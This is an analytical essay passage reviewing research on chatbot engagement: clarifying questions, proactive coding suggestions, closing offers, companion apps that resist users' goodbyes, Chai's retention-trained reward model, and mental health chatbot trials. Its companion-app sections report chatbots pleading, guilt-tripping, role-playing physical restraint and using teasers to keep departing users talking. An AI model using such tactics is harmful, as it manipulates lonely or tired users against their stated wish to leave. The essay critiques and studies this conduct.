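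The break-even calculation should include this drawback. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one answer in ten contains a serious error and that, as in the experiment, asking a question raises the chance of accepting a flawed answer by 13 percentage points. If a missed error wastes an hour, the average loss is about 47 seconds per question. Participants saved roughly that much time by reviewing and evaluating answers more quickly, so the 3% threshold barely changes. If a missed error wastes an eight-hour day, the average loss is over six minutes, and the threshold for *p* rises to almost 60%.

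The more serious the consequences, the more important it is that someone still checks the answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant could recheck the parts it had asked about, or ask the user to compare a proposed schedule with her requirements. The second idea lengthens the conversation with another question, but it prompts the user to review details she is likely to skip.

### Questions that encourage people to think

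If a researcher proposes to survey office workers about stress, a chatbot that asks "What would change your mind?" might help her more than one that writes a polished questionnaire. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) use the term *model curiosity* for questions like this, which explore gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. They don't claim that the model feels curious. They put requests for missing details in a different category, and class "Would you like me to continue?" as "engagement maintenance".

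Borah and her colleagues examined four public collections of conversations and found that only 17–28% of the assistants' questions were curious in this sense. Users tended to write longer and more inquisitive replies after these questions than after other kinds. This is only an association, because people who are already interested in a topic may attract more curious questions and write more anyway. The researchers compared similar conversations to reduce this problem but couldn't rule it out. Across users' next five replies, they found less curiosity after these questions in the first three and little difference in the last two, which makes the association seem less reliable.

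The researchers also showed 50 people alternative responses to the same messages. Participants most often preferred a direct answer, but more often picked the curious question as the response that made them want to keep thinking. They were more open to questions when the user wanted advice, creative help or help framing research, and less open when the user wanted an explanation. Raters agreed that 18 of 93 curious questions were useful and that 39 weren't; the rest were unclear.

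A preference for direct answers isn't enough reason to give them, since students also tend to prefer help that teaches them less. But a professional has a stronger claim than a student to decide how much thinking to hand over. If the researcher has settled her design and asks for ten survey items, questions about her assumptions distract her unless the assistant has spotted a serious flaw.

### Suggestions during the task

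Programming assistants offer a good test of unprompted suggestions, because the software can record whether people open, dismiss or ignore them. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added such a feature to a code editor made by the software company JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal work for five days. The assistant offered to improve their code 229 times, at three kinds of moment:

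- After a developer committed changes, which means saving a finished piece of work to the project's history, developers opened 52% of suggestions.
- After an unclear request to the AI, they opened 46%.
- After a developer had turned down an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%.

One developer said that the suggestions she got after declining an edit felt "like advertisement". She may sometimes have declined because she wanted a different solution, but often she seems to have wanted to get on with her work. A companion app makes a similar mistake when it takes a goodbye as a chance to send another message, though the consequences can be worse for a lonely user.

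Although 66% of the developers thought the feature helped them finish tasks faster, only 27% rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. They took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggested code in chats the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. That may be right, but developers probably started chats about harder problems. They may also have checked the assistant's suggestions less carefully, since Zheng's participants let more errors through as they got faster. Without checking the quality of the accepted code, we can't tell which explanation is better.

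Other research suggests that timing matters. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month study in which changing when code suggestions appeared raised the share that developers accepted from 4.9% to 18.6%. Developers still turned down more than four in five, so each suggestion has to be easy to ignore. The paper also cites a study of 65 participants in which 90% preferred an assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was persistently active.

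The same paper cites estimates that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on security or a program's overall structure. If a suggestion takes away 10 minutes of concentration and saves half an hour when it is useful, it has to be useful more than a third of the time to save time overall. A small notice in the corner of the screen should take away far less, and a warning that the developer is about to delete a customer database is worth almost any interruption.

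Commits give programmers a convenient boundary between tasks, but many other jobs have none. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a week-long trial of writing assistants that offered help unprompted. Writers felt the timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. Someone writing a first draft might find a comment about a weak argument annoying, but be grateful for it an hour later when revising.

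### Offers at the end of a reply

A closing offer doesn't interrupt the work, which is already done. If each offer takes three seconds to read and saves 15 seconds of typing when accepted, offers save time overall when the user accepts more than one in five. But if she accepts an offer of slides she doesn't need and spends ten minutes tidying them, she loses as much time as 40 useful offers would save in typing. Offers are most useful when they mention something she might not have known the assistant could do, and least useful when they appear after every reply.

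OpenAI has treated some of these endings as a fault. On 16 March 2026, it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The second is clearly a teaser, but "If you want, I can add the regional figures" may be an ordinary offer. If the manager needs those figures for her meeting, though, the assistant should have already included them.

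Users who dislike these closing offers may struggle to turn them off. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes one writer's attempts. A setting that seemed meant for this made no difference, and neither did the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions". Telling ChatGPT never to end a response with a question finally worked. However, this rule could also suppress a clarifying question that would have prevented rework, so a separate switch for closing offers would be better.

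OpenAI now relies less on detailed rules of this kind. In October 2026 it rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most style rules. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Relying on judgment is sensible for closing offers, since the right number depends on the task, but it will also make the offers harder for users to predict.

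### What counts as success at work

Time spent is an especially poor measure at work, because a good assistant often makes the conversation shorter. If a well-chosen clarifying question lets the user finish quickly, that conversation scores lower than an hour of corrections.

According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI has said that it measures success by return visits rather than session length. This is an improvement for a work assistant because it doesn't reward dragging out a task. But people also come back because the first answer was wrong or because their employer pays for only one assistant. Being more helpful also may not bring people back, since participants in the Wayfinding study found one chatbot more helpful but were no more inclined to use it next time.

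Short conversations aren't a reliable sign of success either. In Zheng's experiment, people who had answered clarifying questions asked for changes to 40% of answers, compared with 54% in the other group. This would look like a clear improvement in a company's logs, which wouldn't show that these people also accepted more errors.

A better measure is the total time it takes to get a correct result, including time spent answering the assistant's questions, checking its work and fixing mistakes later. If a board member finds a wrong total during a meeting, the time spent correcting it should count too. Companies can't measure this from chat logs alone, because people often make corrections in a spreadsheet or an email, but they can check a sample of finished work. Employers pay for the wasted hours, so they have a reason to check even where laws on companion chatbots exempt productivity tools.

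## Companion apps: messages that delay a goodbye

Employers can check whether a work assistant wasted anyone's time. This is harder to judge with a companion chatbot, because it has no task to finish and the user may have wanted a long conversation. But when a user writes that he is going to bed, he has made clear that he wants to stop, and a reply designed to keep him talking is probably an engagement hook.

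In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. They searched conversations for 60 common phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These phrases appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. In an earlier experiment on loneliness, the figure was 11.8%.

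People said goodbye more often after longer conversations, in some cases more than half the time. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving. De Freitas says in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a company whose app earns money from engagement is tempted to use that moment to delay them.

### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells "real". It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, starting a new conversation or account each time so that the app's memory wouldn't affect the result. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative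 ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | A description of grabbing the user's arm, then "No, you're not going." | 13% |
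| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could contain more than one tactic. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none.

The paper reports that 37% of replies were manipulative, excluding those from Flourish. An earlier version gave 43%, and De Freitas and colleagues don't explain the change. Their counts for each app support the 37% figure, since 374 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps were manipulative. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31%, so its exclusion can't explain the earlier figure. The paper's closing discussion still refers to "nearly half" of replies, which looks like a leftover from the earlier version.

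Neither percentage is a share of all conversations, because most people leave without saying goodbye. If users of the five apps say goodbye in 11–23% of conversations, as people did in the three other datasets, about 4–9% of conversations would include one of these messages. Heavy users would probably see more of them.

The 37% also covers everything from mild remarks to threats. Some are things a friend might well say, such as "You're leaving already?", while about 5% of replies from the five apps used coercive restraint. Some of that restraint may be role-play. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role-play in 68% of the chat sessions that Character.AI users shared for their earlier survey. Some users may want a possessive character who tries to stop them leaving. But the researchers had told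 GPT-4o to keep the conversation casual, so it hadn't asked for one.

A companion app can let users leave without trying to delay them, as Flourish did. This may be because its stated purpose is wellness, but Flourish is also a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from long sessions. Among the other five apps, the rate of messages that delayed a goodbye varied more than fourfold. It is therefore hard to predict how an app will respond to a goodbye just from knowing that it is a companion.

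### What happens after the message

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Each person then had to send a goodbye. One group got a friendly farewell in return, and each of the other groups got one of five tactics (the researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye). Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

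In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The comparison group read a plainer farewell. The last column of the table comes from this experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
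| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 (difference not significant) |
| Coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 (difference not significant) |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's best-known result is that manipulative farewells raise engagement, measured by the number of messages, by up to 14 times. People who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.37 more messages on average than the control group, which is over 14 times that group's average of 0.23. The multiple is large because more than three quarters of the control group left without sending another message. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

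A single eighty-second delay does little harm, but it might matter to someone who is short of sleep and gets such a message every night. We can't tell from the experiment how long real users would stay. Participants said goodbye because the instructions required it, so some may not have wanted to stop. They also had no history with Jessie, whereas a Replika user may be saying goodnight to a chatbot he regards as his girlfriend.

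The researchers also asked people how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out message kept people longer. For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the feelings.

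The conversations fit the same explanation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and about three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it. One participant, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Both messages would count as engagement in a company's logs.

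The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. The fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well after both, so it doesn't require much of a bond with the chatbot.

Companies have some reason to avoid cruder tactics such as pleading and coercion, which made people much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. These were only stated intentions about an app that nobody had used. The fear-of-missing-out message, which kept people longest, had no detectable effect on either intention. Readers rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell, but not enough to put them off. *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity draws people in less easily when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas argues that regulators may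 need to step in where users don't notice the tactic.

### How Chai trained for retention

De Freitas and colleagues couldn't establish whether the messages came from training, developers' instructions or something else. The companion app Chai has published an unusually clear account of one possible route. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a method with three steps:

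1. For millions of past replies, Chai recorded whether the user wrote back and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.
2. It used these records to train a *reward model*, a second, smaller model that estimated how likely a new reply was to keep the user talking.
3. In live chats, the chatbot generated four possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

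The chatbot's own training didn't change at this stage. Chai simply became choosier about which of its replies to send.

Suppose a user writes that he needs to sleep, and two of the four candidate replies are "Sleep well!" and "Wait, you haven't heard what happened today." The simplest version of Chai's method counted every reply that ended a conversation as a failure. "Sleep well!" would usually count as a failure, while the teaser would often get an answer and count as a success, so the reward model could learn to score the teaser higher.

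We would expect this from the labels, but Irvine and colleagues didn't examine goodbyes. Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them in the later audit, which is another reason for doubt. The company may have changed its method by then, or the characters and instructions may matter more than the method.

Chai tested three reward models on new users for 30 days. The table compares each with the same chatbot without a reward model.

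| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise would mean the app kept 13 users for every 10 it kept before. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations but raised retention roughly twice as much. Even a company that cares only about retention therefore has a reason not to maximise chat length.

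Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back, and they saw entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot. That view is reasonable for someone choosing between a chatbot and a television series. But the researchers didn't measure whether users slept less, saw their friends less often or felt better after a month.

### A year of companion use

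The best longer-term evidence comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured well-being, how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. In the second survey, the researchers also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

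People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and also used them more for companionship. Those who scored higher on any of the three aspects at the second survey spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for *social displacement*, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people.

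The associations were very small. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, or a few hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale. Use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later.

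The study also can't show which came first. The researchers accounted for how people felt at the start, which is an advantage over a single survey. But they asked about time with other people only at the end, so they couldn't see whether it had fallen. Someone who lost a job or became depressed during the year might have gone out less, felt worse and turned to a chatbot as a result. Two trials, each lasting a month, give better evidence about cause because they randomly assigned people to chatbots that behaved differently.

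Another problem is that 63% of the original participants didn't return. Most had left the recruitment platform, which is a harmless reason, but those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used the apps less intensively. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a standard statistical correction, which can't remove differences they didn't measure. Their earlier survey had also found that more intensive use went with *higher* well-being, so we shouldn't rely much on either result alone.

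### Teenagers and the loss of a companion

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s during this research. It announced the ban in October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*), and the ban took effect on 25 November. Teenagers can still use a restricted version with a two-hour daily limit, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

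KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that some teenagers might harm themselves when the ban took away their chatbots. Character.AI reduced teenagers' hours gradually and gave them lists of mental health resources. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which adult Replika users described something like grief after the company removed erotic role-play.

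The more attached users become to a companion, the more vulnerable they are to the company's decisions and misfortunes. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale of its data, which they say includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, notes that many of the young users had treated the chatbots as therapists or romantic partners. Users had no say in who would buy the platform, including those who had confided in a character for years. In December, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million and said the platform would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363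 Sales Auction*, 2026).

### What the case for companionship covers

Companion apps can still benefit their users. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots improved people's mood in the short term and made them less lonely, and one that linked a chatbot to suicide prevention. De Freitas himself has found that companions reduce loneliness, mainly because users feel heard. Someone who is housebound or recently widowed may get more from an hour with a companion app than from an hour of television.

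A companion app can't make users feel heard without engagement behaviours such as follow-up questions, memory and warmth. If a user mentions that his sister is in hospital and the chatbot never brings it up again, it has failed at what he uses it for. Banning relationship-seeking behaviour in every product would therefore defeat the purpose of companion apps.

This defence is weaker when a companion app resists a goodbye. It justifies behaviour that gives users the company they came for, but someone who says goodbye has had enough company for now. Resistance doesn't seem necessary for the benefits either. In one of De Freitas's loneliness studies, 314 people talked to a companion in daily 15-minute sessions for a week. A companion can evidently offer comfort in short sessions with a fixed end. De Freitas told Karpas that, in theory, developers could provide the benefits without the manipulation.

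Defenders could reply that human friends often resist goodbyes, and that "So soon?" is a compliment. That is a fair defence of the mildest tactic, premature exit, which kept people for only 27 seconds longer than a friendly farewell and didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit the app. If the user says goodbye again and the chatbot wishes him goodnight, little harm is done. Unlike a friend, though, a chatbot doesn't give up part of its evening to keep talking, and the company may earn money from every extra minute.

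Pleading is much harder to defend. The message "I exist solely for you" falsely implies that a lonely user will hurt someone by going to bed. Users don't agree to pleading just by downloading a companion app. An adult can ask for a clingy character as part of a story, but the app should then let him step outside the story and leave.

A companion app can say "before you go" without delaying the goodbye. If a user has asked for a reminder to take her tablets, goodnight is a good time to give it, and "Before you go, remember your tablets" needs no answer. But if the app says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", she has to reply to find out what it is. An app that has something worth saying can include it in the farewell or bring it up the next day.

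A chatbot can be warm without delaying a goodbye. In the first experiment, the control group's farewell wished people "a calm and peaceful day", and most of them left without writing again. A companion that remembers the user's sister is in hospital could say it hopes she is better tomorrow, which shows interest and still lets the user leave. Companies should make an exception when a goodbye suggests that the user may be about to harm themselves, because a polite farewell could be dangerous.

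## Mental health chatbots: treatment needs patients to keep using it

Someone who stops using a depression programme after two days misses nearly all of the treatment, while someone who stops opening a companion app loses some company. Clinicians therefore want people to keep coming back, as companion companies do. But clinicians also want patients to recover and leave, and a business that charges by the month gains less from that.

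Mental health is the hardest case for a rule that lets useful products encourage engagement but restricts it in companions. Treatment needs reminders, warmth and memory of personal details, much as companionship does. Yet some anxious patients would use a chatbot in ways that keep them anxious.

### How quickly people give up

*Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) measured the use of 93 popular Android apps for anxiety, depression and emotional well-being. The data came from a panel of phone users rather than the developers. For the median app, only 3.9% of the people who had installed and tried it opened it on day 15, and 3.3% on day 30. Apps for breathing exercises did worst, with a median of 0% on day 30, compared with 4.7% for meditation apps.

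These figures date from 2017 and 2018, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. They also don't count people who use an app once a week but didn't open it that day. And a person who has learned a breathing exercise may no longer need an app for it.

People drop out much less often in trials. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a review of 23 studies, gives a median dropout rate of 18.7%, with a range of 0% to 66%. Trial participants often have regular contact with researchers, who may also pay them. Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*, cite a review in which people used programmes about four times as much in trials as in everyday life. A chatbot that works in a trial may therefore do much less for people who download it on their own. Smith and colleagues add that low motivation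 and poor concentration are symptoms of many mental health conditions, so the illness can make people stop using a programme.

### How much use is enough?

The evidence that patients who stop early would benefit from using a programme more is weaker than one might expect. *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021) pooled results from 25 trials, mostly of online courses. People who used a programme more tended to improve more, but the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.24), so differences in use accounted for about 6% of the differences in improvement. Some of the correlation may exist because people who feel better find the next lesson easier and so use the programme more.

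Nearly all the studies Gan and colleagues reviewed counted completed lessons or exercises rather than minutes. Four studies of programmes without a human guide recorded time, and only one found that people who spent longer improved significantly more. In two of the other three, people who completed more of the programme improved more, though time spent made no significant difference. These results support the idea of effective engagement, because they suggest that what patients do matters more than how long they spend.

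People can keep using a self-help app without doing the hardest part of the treatment. *Does remote match reality?* compared an app for panic disorder with face-to-face therapy. More than 85% of app users completed all the lessons about their condition, but only 56.4% did the minimum of five exercises in which they deliberately brought on symptoms or faced a feared situation, and a quarter recorded none. Facing feared situations is a central part of treatment for panic, so the app's logs could show high engagement even when someone was avoiding much of the treatment.

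Smith and colleagues, a group of researchers, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness, found no clear evidence that more engagement improves outcomes. They want developers to establish a "target dose" for each treatment. The dose may be small, and they cite a single guided online session that reduced intrusive memories of trauma experienced at work. They use the term *e-attainment* for when people stop because they have reached their goals.

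Suppose two patients stop using a chatbot on day 12. One has overcome his fear of lifts, and the other is too depressed to pick up her phone. A company that looks only at retention would count both as losses and might send both the same message. A short symptom questionnaire would help the company tell them apart, if they answered it.

### The Therabot trial

Michael Heinz and his colleagues at Dartmouth College produced the best-known evidence that a chatbot based on a large language model can treat mental illness. Their chatbot, Therabot, draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They trained it on dialogues that experts had written or selected.

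The researchers recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group to chat every day. For another four weeks, the group could still use it but received no prompts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial, gives these results for depression, measured on a standard questionnaire:

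| Time since the start | Average change with Therabot | Average change on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 points | −2.63 points |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 points | −4.22 points |

A fall of five points is enough to matter clinically. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more with Therabot. After four weeks, the groups differed by a little over 0.8 standard deviations on both measures, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

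The gap in depression scores was 3.5 points when the daily prompts stopped and 3.7 points a month later. Patients may therefore need reminders only for a while, although the trial had no comparison group without prompts.

C4TBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre, reports that participants sent an average of 260 messages and used Therabot on 24 days for 6.18 hours in total, or about 15 minutes on each day of use. The summary describes this as four weeks of use, but at least one person used Therabot on 60 days, so the totals must include time after those four weeks. The Replika and ChatGPT users in Manoli and colleagues' study of companionship would have reached 6.18 hours in about two weeks. One person in the Dartmouth trial sent 1,557 messages, but the trial didn't vary how much people used Therabot, so it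 can't show whether the last thousand of those messages helped.

Participants also reported a *therapeutic alliance* with Therabot similar to that between outpatients and human therapists. This is the working bond between patient and therapist, including agreement on what the treatment is for and what the patient will do. *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses*, a review of earlier research, links a stronger alliance to greater engagement, which may in turn improve results, but the data are limited. Fondness alone is not an alliance, since a user can love a companion chatbot that has never asked what she wants to change. A patient with a good alliance may even be annoyed with her therapist for sending her back to the supermarket where she once panicked.

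The trial's main weakness is that its control group was a waiting list. People on the list knew they were getting nothing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of CBT from the effect of having something attentive to talk to. Heinz and his colleagues wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025)). That is a good reason not to prescribe one, but their trial doesn't show that Therabot works better than a companion chatbot.

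Trained staff also read every Therabot reply after it went out. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. At the same rate, staff for an app with a million patients would need to step in about 260,000 times. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but some patients would still have suicidal thoughts.

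### Evidence since Therabot

Later research finds smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, finds a moderate benefit for depression across ten studies (0.40 standard deviations) and practically none for anxiety across eight (0.03). Therabot's large effect on anxiety is therefore unusual, and staff involvement or the comparison with a waiting list may explain part of it.

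How unwell people are at the start may also matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a multi-institution trial of a chatbot meant to build on people's strengths. The chatbot had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers think this is partly because participants didn't have clinical levels of symptoms. If so, the case for urging people to keep using a treatment chatbot doesn't apply to everyone who downloads a wellness app.

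In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, where some of the researchers work. Symptoms fell substantially on average within ten weeks, and people who used the chatbot more or formed an early alliance with it did better. The study had no comparison group, and some participants would probably have improved anyway. Even so, 57.2% of participants fell into a group that didn't respond. Many of them may need a different treatment, so the link between use and improvement isn't a good reason to keep them chatting.

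*GenAI-DBT* (November 2026), a small trial, separates engagement from benefit more clearly. It compares three ways for 45 university students to practise mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. Students kept to the programme in 71.4% of weeks with a chatbot designed for these skills, 53.3% with an ordinary website and 42.3% with a general-purpose chatbot. Their own reports of how they were doing differed less. With about 15 students in each group, these figures are only suggestive, but they don't support the idea that people will stick with a treatment just because a chatbot delivers it.

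### A chatbot that imitates the user

Some researchers have tried to raise engagement by changing who the chatbot pretends to be. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) built "self-clones" that copied a user's writing style. Each of 180 people first spent about nine minutes comforting a chatbot that played a friend with self-doubt. For 120 of them, the researchers used their messages to create a clone that posed as the person's future self, who had already overcome the problem they wanted to discuss. Half of the clones also copied how the person gave support, such as whether they preferred to offer advice or sympathy. The other 60 people talked to "Sam", an ordinary counsellor chatbot.

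The idea comes from a therapy exercise in which a patient speaks to an empty chair as if another person or another part of herself were sitting in it. Some participants enjoyed it, and one signed off with "Thanks me, you've been great".

The researchers report that clones increased emotional and cognitive engagement, but this applies only to the 64 people who found their clone believable. They averaged about 25.2 on an engagement questionnaire, compared with 23.4 for people who talked to Sam. All clone users together averaged 22.4, which wasn't significantly different from the Sam group. These figures imply that people who didn't find their clone believable averaged about 19.3.

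Comparing the believers with everyone in Sam's group isn't a fair test, because people with a more positive attitude to AI were more engaged across the whole study and may also have been more likely to believe in a clone. Low self-esteem seems to have made belief harder, which is a serious drawback in a mental health tool. One participant said of the wise future self, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person."

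When 66 people talked to their clones again ten weeks later, their engagement was about the same, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the scores. But the study didn't measure symptoms, and it excluded people with severe problems. It therefore doesn't show whether an engaging conversation with a clone of oneself helps, or whether it might encourage someone with harsh thoughts to dwell on them.

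### More days of use without better results

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot that measured both use and outcomes. Participants were divided into three groups, and 81 people finished. One group got a simple chatbot that summarised their food diaries using fixed templates. Another got the same summaries in more varied wording from a language model. The third group also got counselling every Friday about problems such as eating under stress, in which the chatbot offered comfort, a more positive way to see the problem and a suggestion.

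| Measure | Simple chatbot, week 1 → week 7 | Full version, week 1 → week 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of use per week | 5.3 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Messages per week | 23 → 10 | 28 → 13 |
| Positive mood score | 15.5 → 15.4 | 14.3 → 14.3 |

The number of days people used the chatbot fell significantly less with the full version, although people in both groups sent far fewer messages by the end. Neither diet nor mood improved consistently. Only one of 18 comparisons of diet between the groups was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce.

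Li and colleagues ran the trial in 2024 with a small model, and a current model would probably give better advice. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants received weekly vouchers for taking part. It still shows that people can return to a chatbot more often without getting more from it. Some participants found the counselling generic or counterproductive. One objected to the chatbot's comforting description of snacking as a way to fuel the body, which could encourage the habit the person was trying to change.

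### How chatbots respond to vulnerable users

Many people look for support from chatbots that no clinician designed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) audited about 47,000 messages between users and three chatbots. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 145 of the conversations. The other 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that was given memory of their earlier chats.

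The researchers sorted users' messages into five types: distress with an outside cause, distress from within, requests for help, significant beliefs, and messages that expressed nothing vulnerable. They sorted the chatbots' replies into seven types. Another AI model did most of the labelling, and two researchers checked a sample. The examples below are invented.

| Type of reply | Example | Share of all replies |
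|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | "What happened after that?" | 18.2% |
| Practical advice | "Try writing the worry down." | 15.2% |
| Emotional validation | "That sounds exhausting." | 10.6% |
| Care and availability | "I'm here whenever you need me." | 6.3% |
| Boundary, challenge or referral | "A doctor should look at this." | 2.1% |
| Agreement with a belief | "You're right, nobody can be trusted." | 1.9% |
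| Other | Small talk, role-play or a missed cue | 45.7% |

These shares describe whole conversations, and two thirds of users' messages showed no vulnerability. More than half of all messages came from Replika, mostly from a few very long conversations. The labelling model missed many boundaries, challenges and referrals, so the true figure for those is higher than 2.1%.

Chu and colleagues compared the chatbots by estimating how likely each was to give each type of reply to each type of message. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a system's apparent preferences from its behaviour. When users described internal distress, such as hopelessness, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions. The conversations came from different people in different settings,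 so the differences in replies may not be due entirely to the chatbots.

Over the four weeks, the estimated chance that GPT-4.1 would ask a distressed user a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week when the distress came from within and about six when it had an outside cause. A simpler count showed the decline only for distress with an outside cause. When the distress came from within, GPT-4.1 also set more limits and referred more people elsewhere, but it rarely challenged what they said.

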